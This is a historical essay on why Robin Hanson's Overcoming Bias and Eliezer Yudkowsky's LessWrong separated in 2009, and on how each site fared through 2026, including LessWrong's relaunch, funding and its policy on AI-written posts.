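Hanson's second LessWrong post, *The Costs of Rationality*, appeared on 3 March 2009. He defined being more rational as "better believing what is true", given one's limited information and capacity for analysis. He wrote that rationality can help people get what they want, but that people evolved to pursue goals that true beliefs often obstructed. Someone who mainly wanted love, respect, beauty or success might do better without being more rational. Hanson also wondered whether people who say they want the truth whatever the consequences just like the heroic image. He advised readers to ask themselves, before joining "this quixotic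 quest", whether they might prefer to limit their rationality to practical subjects where others welcome it.

Commenters connected the post with Yudkowsky's slogan that "rationalists should win". One described a person whose friends and possible partners all believe in God. Admitting to atheism would do this person a lot of harm, and most people lie badly, so it might be best to believe what everyone else does. Another commenter pointed out that Hanson was defining rationality as true belief, whereas Yudkowsky had been criticising a decision theory that leads to losing choices. The two positions are compatible, and a third commenter proposed calling them "truth" and "winning". But Yudkowsky wanted as many rationalists as he could get, while Hanson, writing on a site that had not yet opened to authors, was advising newcomers to think twice about becoming rationalists.

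Hanson was also wary of groups. In the biography on *Robin Hanson*, he wrote "I'm not a joiner" and described rebelling against any group with "our beliefs", especially one whose members had to keep their criticisms private. The economics website Econlib quoted his warning about the pleasure of sharing with friends a belief that most others reject. He called the feeling evil and told readers to "take no pleasure when you and your associates disagree with others". The Econlib writer wondered whether he should therefore stop holding Overcoming Bias meetups, but invited readers to one at his home near Washington on Friday 13 March 2009.

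The two men also gave different reasons for putting rationality before other causes. According to Econlib's (2007) summary, Hanson reasoned that anyone with a cause will find that others disagree, if only about how important it is, and that those others are usually more right than the person thinks. People should therefore work on their own biases before attaching themselves to a cause. In Hanson's version, becoming more rational may lead people to drop their causes, while Yudkowsky expected greater rationality to bring the right causes more supporters.

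This stemmed from an older disagreement about how far to defer to others. Under the "modesty argument", two honest reasoners who disagree should both adopt the average of their starting probabilities. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Article summaries*, Hanson seemed to accept the argument and Yudkowsky did not.

### "Rational Me or We?"

Hanson set out his alternative most directly in a March 2009 LessWrong post called "Rational Me or We?". LessWrong members liked to compare rationality to a martial art, and at least one reader had hoped since November for a "rationality dojo". Hanson replied that martial arts are useful for someone caught unarmed in a dark alley, but that most people stay safe by living in peaceful neighbourhoods and paying others to learn to fight. In their discussions, LessWrong members seemed to him to assume a similar worst case for thinking, in which each person has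 to work everything out alone, from fixed information, without trusting anyone else.

Hanson was more interested in how people could "join together to believe truth". He thought that designing institutions for this was easier than designing tests of how well isolated individuals reason. In a subsidised prediction market, for example, somebody puts up money to make accurate betting worthwhile. People can then bet on the subjects they know best and rely on the market's prices for the rest. Nobody needs to master every bias, because specialists can look for prices that one bias has distorted and profit by correcting them.

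Hanson had used aid to Africa as an example in a comment to Yudkowsky. He would trust a market that estimated Africa's future economic output at various levels of aid, rather than any one economist. In such a market, traders bet on what output will be if aid is high and, separately, on what it will be if aid is low. The organisers cancel the bets whose condition isn't met. The gap between the two prices shows how much difference the traders expect aid to make.

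Readers raised several good objections. One argued that people must already be fairly rational to accept a good institution. If a hundred doctors were asked whether they wanted the truth about what helps their patients, all of them would sincerely say yes, but most would then dismiss evidence about the flaws of the health system and call any institution that confirmed it biased. Another reader doubted that a market of experts in separate fields would have come up with new ideas that cross fields, such as Yudkowsky's on safe AI, before anyone could bet on them. A third pointed out that a bystander who knows how to restart a heart can save someone before the paramedics arrive.

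Others supported Hanson. One mentioned Polymath, a project begun by the mathematician Timothy Gowers in which many people collaborated online on an open problem. Gowers and another leading mathematician, Terence Tao, dominated the discussion, but several breakthroughs came from little-known or anonymous commenters. Another reader cited the courts, where each lawyer argues for one side and hides its weaknesses, but the system as a whole is fairly good at bringing out the evidence.

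Yudkowsky replied that he was interested in group methods too, but suspected that one could build better systems "out of smarter bricks". He didn't think the peaceful society in Hanson's comparison existed yet for reasoning. He called prediction markets "lonely outposts of light", and a public outcry had destroyed Hanson's own market for the US defence agency. Hanson answered that Yudkowsky did seem to see himself as an isolated survivalist in a world of aliens.

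Yudkowsky answered this partly with numbers. He supposed that an ideal institution needed a million supporters. In a world of six billion people, the most rational 0.02 per cent number 1.2 million, so the institution would need nearly all of them. He thought that even these people were not rational enough to support it, and that they might have other plans. He saw better odds for an institution that could start with a small group, or for an effort to raise more people to a high standard. He added that he and Hanson both wanted a world with excellent institutions and many good reasoners, but that he didn't think he lived in one.

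Hanson and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed largely about where to start. Hanson's post on status somewhat supports Yudkowsky and the reader who brought up doctors, because it lists several well-designed institutions that people don't want. But it doesn't follow that training is the remedy. If people reject prediction markets because they would rather be close to an admired leader, a course in probability may not change their minds, and a designer who understands that motive might find a way to satisfy it.

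A LessWrong member made a similar comparison in *Individual rationality is a matter of life and death*, writing that the site's two "prophets" had extraordinary goals that most people don't share. Hanson's was futarchy, his proposal that voters choose a country's goals and betting markets choose the policies to reach them. Yudkowsky's concerned AI, which was temporarily banned as a topic on the site.

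### The debate about AI

Hanson and Yudkowsky had publicly debated AI a few months earlier, in November and December 2008 according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might improve itself so quickly that it far surpassed the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to come from many contributors across the economy, as it usually had before.

Their views on AI fit their views on rationality. If one small project may decide the future, it matters a great deal that the few people working on it think well, whereas shared rules and incentives matter more if many organisations contribute to the progress. Hanson made this connection in "Rational Me or We?", where he granted that martial-arts rationality might suit "isolated survivalist Einsteins" who had to stop "the coming robot rampage" alone.

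Neither man's account suggests that the debate caused the split, and the order of events counts against it. In *whither ob*, on 17 November, Yudkowsky described the debate as still to come, but he had already decided to end his daily posts and try to start a community. GreaterWrong dates two early posts in the debate, "The Weak Inside View" and "The First World Takeover", to 18 and 19 November. The January plan to join the two sites came after the debate had ended. Later relations between the two men can't have been very bad, since the Singularity Institute, under its new name, published the exchange as a book by both of them, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

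### What the two men said

In November 2008, Yudkowsky explained why he wanted a change. He and Hanson both wanted to spend less time blogging, and he wanted a community with voting software. These were reasons to start something new, but not to keep the sites separate. When the editors later dropped the plan to join the sites, he didn't explain why.

Yudkowsky's later recollection is no more detailed. He wrote on his website that he had blogged at "the econblog Overcoming Bias by Robin Hanson", which "then forked off" LessWrong. He described the blog as Hanson's, although it had been a group blog when he wrote for it.

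In his reply to the charge of a purge, Hanson agreed that Yudkowsky had left to build a community. On an early version of his *About* page, which a reader quoted on LessWrong in 2009, he mentioned the drift in topics and the move, and praised his "fantastic co-blogger". He also explained why he had made Overcoming Bias his own. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason and co-author of the blog Marginal Revolution, had warned him from the start that a blog is best defined by its lead authors' personalities, not its topic, and Hanson had "learned he was right".

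The current Overcoming Bias page still mentions the drift and the move but leaves out Cowen and the compliment. The change probably means little, since the page now also covers several later years and other co-bloggers.

### The June 2009 discussion

In June 2009 a LessWrong member asked why the two sites had split. The member suspected the technical change was "just an excuse" for part of the community to break away, and asked what it would imply if the real reason was social.

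None of the people who answered claimed to have been involved. One thought the simplest hypothesis was that Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed on direction and decided to part. This reader's reasons were that LessWrong was easier to join and more concerned with community, while Overcoming Bias had become explicitly Hanson's. The reader also quoted Hanson's *About* page and thought its warm words about Yudkowsky were typical of a professional disagreement that had ended amicably.

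Someone else asked why Yudkowsky couldn't have pursued his goal on an Overcoming Bias that used LessWrong's software. Two sites meant more work and a divided audience, the commenter argued, which made sense "only" if the two goals contradicted each other. Another commenter suggested a more practical reason, noting that Hanson had said he was apprehensive about running his blog on new software. It was "almost as if" Hanson had once had a bad experience with over-ambitious hypertext software, the commenter wrote. Another reader recognised this as a joke about Xanadu, a long-delayed project to build a more elaborate system of linked documents than the web. Hanson had spent evenings with Xanadu's developers during his years in Silicon Valley, and had helped set up a betting market inside the company in 1990.

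The explanations therefore come from very different sources:

| Explanation | Who gave it |
|---|---|
| Both men wanted to spend less time blogging | Yudkowsky, before the split |
| Yudkowsky wanted a community with voting software | Both men |
| The topics had drifted | Hanson |
| Lead authors define a blog | Hanson, crediting Cowen |
| Hanson was wary of new software | A reader, reporting Hanson |
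| The two disagreed on direction | A reader's inference |
| The software was an excuse | A reader's inference |

### Testing the explanations

The workload explains why the question came up in November 2008, but not why Hanson and Yudkowsky ended up with separate sites. Closing the blog or posting less often would have saved more time than building another website, and Yudkowsky kept posting about once a day after LessWrong opened.

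The best-supported explanation is that Yudkowsky wanted to build a community. He said so before the split, Hanson gave the same reason afterwards, and Yudkowsky spent much of March writing about how such communities should work. This explains why LessWrong exists but not the separation, because under the January plan he would have had his community with Overcoming Bias as its front page.

Hanson's caution about software could explain why Overcoming Bias stayed on TypePad. The January plan would have moved it to new code, and LessWrong's early bugs might have made staying more appealing. The only evidence for his caution is one reader's report of what he said, which gives no quotation or date. If the report is accurate, he probably objected to untested software in particular, since he later used code by LessWrong's developers on his own blog. But his caution would not explain why the editors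 also stopped planning to use Overcoming Bias as a front page, because an editor could have copied good LessWrong posts there by hand.

The claim that the software was an excuse is weaker. The member who made it was right that changing software didn't require a split, but Yudkowsky had asked for voting and threads while he still intended to keep both sites, and members used both features heavily from the first day. It is also unclear who in the community would have wanted an excuse, since most of the established contributors wrote little for LessWrong and Hanson was one of its administrators.

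Topic drift may help explain the split, although Overcoming Bias had ranged widely from its first month and nobody had left over it. Yudkowsky had contributed plenty to the drift himself. In January 2009, according to GreaterWrong, he posted "31 Laws of Fun" and began a science-fiction story about aliens who eat babies. But he wanted LessWrong to keep to rationality itself. In the week that LessWrong opened to authors, Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias about Barack Obama's economic policy and the style of a book on prose.

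Under the January plan, Hanson would presumably have had to publish such notes on LessWrong first, where readers would have voted on whether they belonged. Yudkowsky would have had to either let the new site cover everything or turn away many of Hanson's posts. With separate sites, Yudkowsky could keep his subject narrow and Hanson could write about whatever he liked. Neither man gave this as the reason, but it fits the January comment, apparently by Hanson, that he would accept LessWrong posts only if they were good and relevant to his blog.

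Cowen's advice explains what Hanson did after Yudkowsky decided to leave. Hanson said he had heard it "from the start", but he still ran a group blog for more than two years, so the advice alone had not persuaded him. By then, readers had given him some reason to believe it. In the replies to *Whither OB?*, one reader said they came mainly for Yudkowsky, and another said they mostly liked Hanson's posts and only some of Yudkowsky's. Chris Masse thought the success of Freakonomics disproved the advice, but one successful group blog doesn't show that Overcoming Bias could have kept its readers without one of its two main authors.

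There is little evidence that Hanson and Yudkowsky parted because they disagreed about the blog's direction. They did disagree about what would make people less wrong, and they were arguing about cynicism in the same weeks that the editors revised their plans, between 27 January and 26 February. But they had argued in public since the blog's early days, and had set it up partly for that purpose. The reader who saw signs of a quarrel in the words "fantastic co-blogger" had very little evidence for one, and Hanson's help with the move suggests that he meant the praise.

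The milder explanation, that the two men wanted different things from a website and saw no reason to compromise, is more plausible. Overcoming Bias already existed and LessWrong was nearly finished, so keeping them apart took less work than joining them. The reader who thought that separate sites made sense only if the goals contradicted each other overlooked this. Two goals can also compete for space on one front page without contradicting each other. The missing evidence is what Hanson, Yudkowsky and Bostrom said to each other that February, which none of them seems to have published.

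The reader in the June discussion who had suggested a disagreement over direction as the reason for the split thought that Hanson and Yudkowsky had been "better together" and that neither site yet had the appeal of the old blog.

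## How the two sites fared

Yudkowsky ended his daily posts in late April 2009, and LessWrong kept growing for about two years without them. It then shrank until it nearly became a read-only archive, and recovered after 2017 under its first full-time staff. Overcoming Bias has been steadier. Hanson has written it mostly alone, and it reached its 20th anniversary in November 2026.

### LessWrong without the daily posts

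In its first two months, LessWrong had 65 authors and about 140 posts a month. The best traffic figures come from Google's visitor counts, which Vipul Naik obtained from Kaj Sotala in January 2017. According to *LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January 2017)*, the site had 19.7 million visits and 52.2 million page views in not quite eight years. That is about 18,200 page views a day, roughly twice what Yudkowsky had reported for Overcoming Bias in November 2008, and the average includes LessWrong's worst years. (LessWrong's own history gives "over 15,000 pageviews a day" for the peak. That is a considerable understatement, since a peak can't be below the average.)

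Sources date LessWrong's peak differently because they measure different things. Page views began to fall in early 2012. LessWrong's history page says activity was highest from 2011 to 2013. *Data Analysis of LW*, by a later staff member, shows that most measures peaked around 2011, held steady or slipped until 2015, and then dropped sharply for two years. By any of these dates, LessWrong was busiest well after Yudkowsky's daily posts had ended. The readers who doubted in 2008 that enough people would write for the site were wrong for at least the first few years.

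The members still had a lot of help from Yudkowsky. Ten of the 20 most viewed pages were his posts from Overcoming Bias, including "An Alien God" and two parts of his story about baby-eating aliens. Members wrote the other ten, including "How to Be Happy", with 551,000 views, and "How to Beat Procrastination", with 378,000. Yudkowsky also wrote a popular Harry Potter fan novel about rationality. Robert Mushkatblat and Matthew Graves, known as Vaniver, both found LessWrong through the novel, according to the site's team page, and later helped run it.

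Around 2013 many of LessWrong's core writers left. Scott Alexander started Slate Star Codex and published most of his work there, while Yudkowsky focused on fiction and AI research. Some members were busy with the growing in-person community around San Francisco, or with teaching rationality offline. According to LessWrong's history, prominent writers also wanted their own blogs, where they didn't have to ask whether a subject was "within the bounds of Less Wrong". Hanson had gained the same freedom by keeping Overcoming Bias separate. By 2015, according to the EA Forum, activity on LessWrong was a fraction of what it had been.

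LessWrong coped with losing one main author but not with losing several. In 2017 one member argued that writers and readers attract each other, and that a single great writer can sometimes start this process, as Yudkowsky and Alexander had each done. Yudkowsky had hoped in 2008 that many people with one good story each could fill a site. They could, but many readers seem to have come for particular writers.

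### Whether voting lowered the quality

Readers had predicted that voting would work in a small group but fail in a large one, and that determined groups would rig it. The prediction about rigging partly came true, although the worst offender was one man with many accounts rather than a group. In 2017 a member said they were less willing to post because those accounts might take over the discussion. Reddit had left its defences against cheating out of the code it published, and LessWrong's moderators had little to replace them with. The developers of the new site had to build tools to cancel a user's votes, see who had upvoted a post, and check which internet address an account was using.

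It is harder to say whether voting made the posts worse. Alexander recalled a lot of embarrassing and weird writing, as well as the trolls. Oliver Habryka, who led the relaunch, agreed that the site had failed to separate good posts from bad ones and to enforce its standards. But he blamed weak moderation tools and poor sorting. Editors had stopped promoting posts to the main section, and the Discussion section, added for less polished material, listed posts by date rather than score by default. If he was right, LessWrong suffered because it made too little use of its votes and editors.

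Habryka also thought that some bad posts were unavoidable. He compared new members to undergraduates, who often have naive ideas about how to reform their field and learn by hearing why those ideas are wrong. Leading commenters he interviewed said they had typically needed three to six months to feel comfortable commenting often, and six to eight to feel comfortable posting often. He wanted beginners to keep writing naive essays without everyone having to see them.

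The complaints about quality don't fit the prediction about size very well either, since many of them date from years when the site was shrinking. One former member wrote in late 2016 that people had once posted good things on LessWrong and then stopped. Losing good writers would explain the complaints even if nothing was wrong with the voting.

Votes may even have kept the site from relying on page views, a worse measure of popularity. "Don't Get Offended" had the most page views of any post, 681,000, but a score of only 32. One reader suggested that it did well because it ranked highly in Google searches for that phrase. A post about school examinations had 107,000 views and a score of 4. The later staff kept view counts private because they thought the most viewed posts tended to be close to clickbait or community drama, and they didn't want authors to aim for that.

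### The limits of Reddit's code

The developers of the Effective Altruist Forum, now the Effective Altruism Forum, described its code as a fork of LessWrong's, which was itself a fork of Reddit's. Trike did the work for free, and the forum opened in early September 2014, according to Naik's *Effective Altruism Forum web traffic from Google*.

The forum copied LessWrong's rule that members had to earn karma before they could publish, but set the minimum at 30 instead of the original 20. Members with less karma could email a draft to Ryan Carey, who managed the site. Naik was the first to reach 30, after three days and six contributions, and two others soon followed. Carey planned to lower the minimum to between 10 and 20 after a few weeks so that more people could take part.

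Users also asked for a separate section for short questions and unfinished thoughts. Carey opposed it, partly because a new site needed everyone in one place and partly because LessWrong's division into Main and Discussion had been one of its most hated features. He was also reluctant to ask Trike for anything elaborate while there were bugs to fix. The forum hadn't needed to write its own software, but like LessWrong, it now depended on a company's staff having time to spare.

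LessWrong's developers had found its code hard to work with from the start, and after several years even small changes were slow. Habryka gave the example of link posts, which let members share and discuss a page on another site. He wrote that adding them to the old site took three weeks of getting permission from various people, dealing with open-source and confidentiality procedures, and hiring a contractor who first had to understand the "mysterious Reddit fork". He said he could build the same feature on the new site in an afternoon.

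The code's design made this worse. The developers called it monolithic, meaning that its parts were so closely tied together that changing one required understanding many others. According to *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0*, almost every developer who tried to contribute gave up. The new version's GitHub description nevertheless called the old LessWrong "one of the only successful extensions of the reddit codebase".

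### The relaunch

Nobody was clearly in charge of LessWrong, so better code alone would not have revived it. In late 2016 Anna Salamon called for a revival in *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus*. Alexandros replied that "Eliezer's ghost" was weighing the site down (*All of Alexandros's Comments + Replies*). Yudkowsky had shaped its culture and then left, apparently keeping a veto, and Alexandros couldn't tell who owned the site. He wanted a "benevolent dictator for life", a programmers' term for a project's leader. Another member nominated Vaniver, and others agreed. Vaniver accepted the job and delegated much of it to Habryka.

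Habryka's team had $90,000 in donations, $80,000 of it from the Centre for Effective Altruism, and wrote new software for LessWrong. *LW 2.0 open beta live* (Vaniver, 2017) announced its opening to the public on 20 September. The team planned to let members with at least 1,000 karma vote on whether the new site should replace the old one, and by the spring of 2018 the new site had replaced it.

The new LessWrong changed how the 2009 site promoted posts, ranked them and counted votes. A post first appeared on its author's own page, and moderators or members with high karma could then promote it to the front page. The front page ranked posts with a formula based on Hacker News's, which suits essays better than Reddit's. Votes no longer counted equally. At first, a member's vote was worth the base-5 logarithm of their karma, so a vote from someone with 25 karma counted as two and one from someone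 with 3,125 counted as five. Habryka was also experimenting with a system in which people gained influence when influential members upvoted them, an idea close to the trust metrics that a reader had recommended in 2008.

Yudkowsky was still LessWrong's biggest draw for readers more than eight years after his daily posts ended, so the team asked to publish his new book, *Inadequate Equilibria*, on the site in instalments.

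Activity recovered, but people used the site differently. *Data Analysis of LW* gives these figures from the first year and a half or so:

| Measure | Old LessWrong | After the relaunch |
|---|---|---|
| People posting each month | 100% | About 75% |
| Median length of a post | 500 words | 1,000 words |
| Days a typical user visited per month | 4–5 | 2–3 |
| New users still returning after three months | 20% | 5% |

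The last row is the least certain, because its author had only glanced at the data. Comments did not recover either. In the discussion of Said's graphs in *History of LessWrong*, one member missed the days when there were hundreds of comments a day and they needed their own program to keep up. *Data Analysis of LW* suggests people had once used LessWrong partly for what they later did on Facebook. That would explain why the new site had longer posts and less conversation.

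Ruben Bloom, in *A brief history of LessWrong* (2019), credited the recovery to the site's first full-time developers, since it had previously depended on volunteers. By 2025 the new code was also "buckling under its own weight", and the team spent about eight months of staff time reorganising it, partly because AI coding assistants had trouble navigating it.

### Who runs and pays for it

Since 2021 Habryka's team has been called Lightcone Infrastructure. It also runs a conference centre in Berkeley and has built websites for other projects. Yudkowsky occasionally advises but no longer helps run LessWrong, although the team page lists his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as the domain's owner.

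LessWrong now costs far more than in 2009, when it ran on free code and had one main developer. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given the team more than $2.3 million, the Future Fund $2 million and Open Philanthropy $760,000. All three made grants to reduce risks to humanity's future. Open Philanthropy later added $2.59 million over two years for LessWrong and new projects (*Lightcone Infrastructure General Support*, 2023).

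Several of these sources later ended or shrank. In a December 2025 appeal on GreaterWrong, Habryka wrote that many institutions had cut their support for political or internal reasons, leaving Lightcone dependent on individuals. LessWrong and the smaller projects had used about $1.7 million in donations that year. Lightcone needed roughly $2 million for 2026, and Habryka expected to close it if it raised less than $1.4 million. By June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 raised, just above that minimum.

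The money problems came in 2025, LessWrong's busiest year. The site had almost twice as many users as in previous years, and about 65% more visits and page views. New content more than tripled, but much of it broke the site's rules on AI writing.

### Screening newcomers again

In 2009 anyone with 20 karma could publish at once, but now a moderator has to approve a new member's first post or comment. The staff had already become stricter in 2023, when *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* announced a minimum karma for voting and said that new users' comments would not appear by default. The staff also publish a list of what they reject. *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains that moderators are fallible and often disagree, so other people should be able to catch their mistakes. The list largely removes one weakness of the old editorial board, whose rejections nobody else could see.

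Machine-written submissions have greatly increased the moderators' work. In 2025 Raymond Arnold, one of the moderators, estimated that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting accounts of an "emergent" or "recursive" process they had discovered while talking to a chatbot. A colleague's table showed about eight a day for the latest month, compared with fewer than one a day in the past. Arnold thought the moderators had about 30 new users to deal with each morning, and sometimes 60. They rejected more than half, and probably more than three quarters, for submitting machine-written text.

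The chatbots seem to have been sending these people to LessWrong. One member spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to publish such a discovery, and every answer included the site. About eight months after the first estimate, Arnold was seeing fewer of these accounts but more reports of AI experiments that looked plausible at first glance. Some were good enough that the moderators disagreed about whether they were genuine.

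LessWrong bars first-time writers from using any AI-generated text. In 2026, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* extended automatic screening to established members. The site rejects posts that score too high on an AI-text detector. Members may include AI text only in labelled blocks or collapsible sections. The announcement argues that a post should tell readers what its author believes, and that authors can't properly defend confident sentences generated by AI.

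Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, objected that he might have to label several of his popular posts as machine-written, because he dictated his drafts, had an AI tidy them and then edited the result. Habryka replied that light editing of dictated text was fine, and the detector had given all four of Nanda's examples a score of zero. Arnold wanted the labelled blocks to stand out more, so that people skimming a post wouldn't mistake them for the author's words.

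Another critic wanted moderators to judge posts by their content, regardless of how they were written. The critic counted 507 accepted posts in February 2026, or about 18 a day, roughly four times the rate of March and April 2009. Moderators had rejected only about a dozen posts by hand for AI writing in six months, and the detector had caught nearly all the others.

Yudkowsky had let readers do the first sorting because the editors of Overcoming Bias had no time to vet everything. That works when a post takes longer to write than to judge. Chatbots have made posts quicker to write than to judge, so LessWrong has gone back to checking newcomers before publishing their posts. The Effective Altruism Forum suggests what LessWrong's readers might see without these checks. In *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, a daily reader complained of 15 to 20 posts a day, mostly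 with long, vague titles, and wrote that even reading the list was tiring.

### Overcoming Bias after 2009

Hanson was the sole author of Overcoming Bias for three years, until he took on three co-authors in 2012. *Welcome Carl Shulman* introduced the last of them, and Hanson admitted that he and Shulman had often disagreed. One reader was unimpressed and compared the Google rankings of the new authors' own blogs. Shulman's had 0, the other two had 5, LessWrong had 6 and Overcoming Bias had 7. On that measure, Hanson's blog was still ahead of LessWrong three years after the split, though it was older and had had more time to collect links.

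Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog again in 2013. He later moved it to Substack, a blogging and newsletter service, probably in early 2023. The blog directory ooh.directory counts 122 posts for 2022 and none from February to May 2023, most likely because the old feed had stopped working. The economist Bryan Caplan, a George Mason colleague who had gained readers on Substack, had been urging Hanson to switch. Hanson explained his delay by saying that he also lagged behind in clothes, music and furnishings.

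Gwern, a writer well known on LessWrong, called the move "a bad change". It had removed the tags, monthly archives and lists of posts by author, which had helped people find work from the group blog's early years. Other readers were happy to get posts by email or read them on a phone, and one said having to check the old site was the main reason they had stopped reading Hanson.

Overcoming Bias now has tens of thousands of subscribers, according to its own description. The Future of Humanity Institute, which had backed both sites, closed in 2024, according to George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson*, but Hanson kept blogging. The Overcoming Bias front page lists eight posts for October 2026, mostly about how a society's morals and customs can drift in harmful directions.

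Tyler Cowen's advice that a blog's lead authors define it better than its topic has held up well for Overcoming Bias. The blog has changed its software, subjects and co-authors, but readers still come for Hanson. When writers left LessWrong around 2013, Alexander's readers followed him, which also supports Cowen's advice. LessWrong is the best counterexample, because it had its busiest year without a lead author. But it is as much a forum as a blog, and it needs a paid staff, whereas a personal blog needs little more than its author.

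### Whether the separation was a loss

Salamon's essay contains the best argument that the sites lost something, although she was writing about the later scattering of LessWrong's writers. When a community has one main place to talk, people can assume that others have read the same posts, and anyone who ignores good evidence against their view can expect readers to point it out. After 2009, people who read only one site could miss replies posted on the other. Hanson had started Overcoming Bias because he missed arguing with equals, and the split took away the most productive of them. LessWrong lost regular posts from Hanson, its best critic of the idea that people should mainly train themselves to think better.

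But Yudkowsky was going to stop posting daily anyway, so much of that exchange would have ended even if the sites had been joined. Joining them would hardly have kept the writers who left around 2013 for their own blogs, since they wanted more freedom than a shared site gave them. It would also have exposed Hanson to LessWrong's problems. Under the January 2009 plan, Overcoming Bias would have consisted of posts that editors promoted from LessWrong, and LessWrong's editors eventually stopped promoting posts. Hanson would have needed to separate the sites later, with a larger archive to divide. As it was, he could ignore LessWrong's decline and change his software whenever he liked.

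The separation probably did both sites more good than harm, though it made their shared history harder to follow. For example, Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate about AI is on LessWrong, while Hanson's is on Overcoming Bias. After Overcoming Bias moved to Substack, one reader asked Hanson whether there was any news about the comments.
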